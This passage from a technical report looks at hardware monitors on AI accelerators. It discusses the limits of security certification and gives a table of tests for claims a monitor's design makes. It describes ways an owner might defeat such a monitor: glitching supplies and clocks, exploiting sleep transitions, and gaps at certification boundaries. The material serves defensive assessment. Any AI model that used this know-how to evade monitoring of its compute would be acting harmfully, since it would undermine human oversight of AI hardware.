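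| Expertise | Whether it needs ordinary skills or several specialists | Can hire specialists |
| Knowledge | Whether it needs confidential design documents | May have them, if it helped to build the monitor |
| Access | How many samples it needs, and for how long | May own thousands |
| Equipment | Whether it needs standard, specialised or custom tools | Can afford all of them |

More demanding attacks score more points, and a product passes if every attack that the laboratory considers workable scores above the threshold for the product's level. According to lowRISC, OpenTitan is aiming for AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis, which assumes an attacker with high attack potential. OpenTitan also aims to meet two published sets of requirements, PP-0084 for security chips and PP-0117 for secure subsystems inside larger chips. PP-0117 is the closer match for a monitor built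 into an accelerator.

For smart cards and similar devices, laboratories score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on each device. The separate scores would help an inspector judge the danger to a fleet. The certificate alone would not, because a state could carry out attacks more difficult than those the highest rating requires a device to resist. The certificate also reflects only the attacks that the laboratory knew about at the time.

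### What the certificates leave out

These certification schemes mainly protect secrets, so they can count it as a safe result when a module shuts down or erases its keys under attack. A monitor that does this while the accelerator keeps running has failed, because the owner's aim is to run the accelerator unmonitored.

A cryptographic module can sleep for a week without harm if its keys stay safe, but a monitor must observe the accelerator throughout that week or keep it stopped. Neither certificate requires anyone to test whether a monitor does this. To test it, an assessor would have to disturb the clock, power supply and reset at each step into and out of sleep, while using separate equipment to check whether the accelerator does any work.

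A certificate also applies only within a stated boundary. If the boundary encloses the monitor but not the gate on the accelerator's die, nobody has tested the connection between them, or the effect of a neighbouring chip that draws 1,200 watts. Neither certificate shows that the monitor classifies workloads correctly.

A certified root of trust would still be a good starting point, because it would leave less work for the monitor's assessors. They could then concentrate on one requirement that no existing certificate includes, which is that if the accelerator is working while the monitor is not, the accelerator must stop within a stated time.

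### Claims to test before trusting a monitor

In the statistical rows below, an assessor would expect about three events if the design only just met the limit. Seven or more would then occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so that result would refute the claim.

| Design claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and layout preserve the multi-bit codes | Formal fault analysis of the final netlist | Fewer flips than the design specifies turn "stop" into "permit" |
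| Lockstep detects any single bit flip | Fault-resistant partitioning, plus a separate analysis of the sleep controller | One undetected flip that changes an output |
| Sensors trip before the logic fails | Low voltage and short cycles, separately and together, at every permitted temperature | A wrong result with no alarm |
| The sensors cover every supply | Glitches on each supply in every state and transition | A useful fault with no alarm on any supply |
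| A glitch succeeds at most once in a million attempts | 3 million attempts at the worst settings found | Seven or more successes |
| Ten alarms lock the monitor | Repeated alarms, with a power cut or reset after each one | An eleventh attempt without an inspector's permission |
| Keys do not survive a supply collapse | Slow and fast drops at both ends of the temperature range | Any part of a key remains when power returns |
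| The accelerator stops within a millisecond of the monitor's failure | Stop the monitor's clock, supply and reset in turn while the accelerator works | Any work after the millisecond has passed |
| The accelerator cannot run while the monitor sleeps | Glitches at every step into and out of sleep | Any work before the monitor's valid reply |
| The log has no hidden gaps | Thousands of sleeps and supply dips, timed by an outside clock | Missing time that the log does not record |
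| A device raises at most one false alarm per century | 3,600 devices running demanding workloads for a month | Seven or more false alarms |
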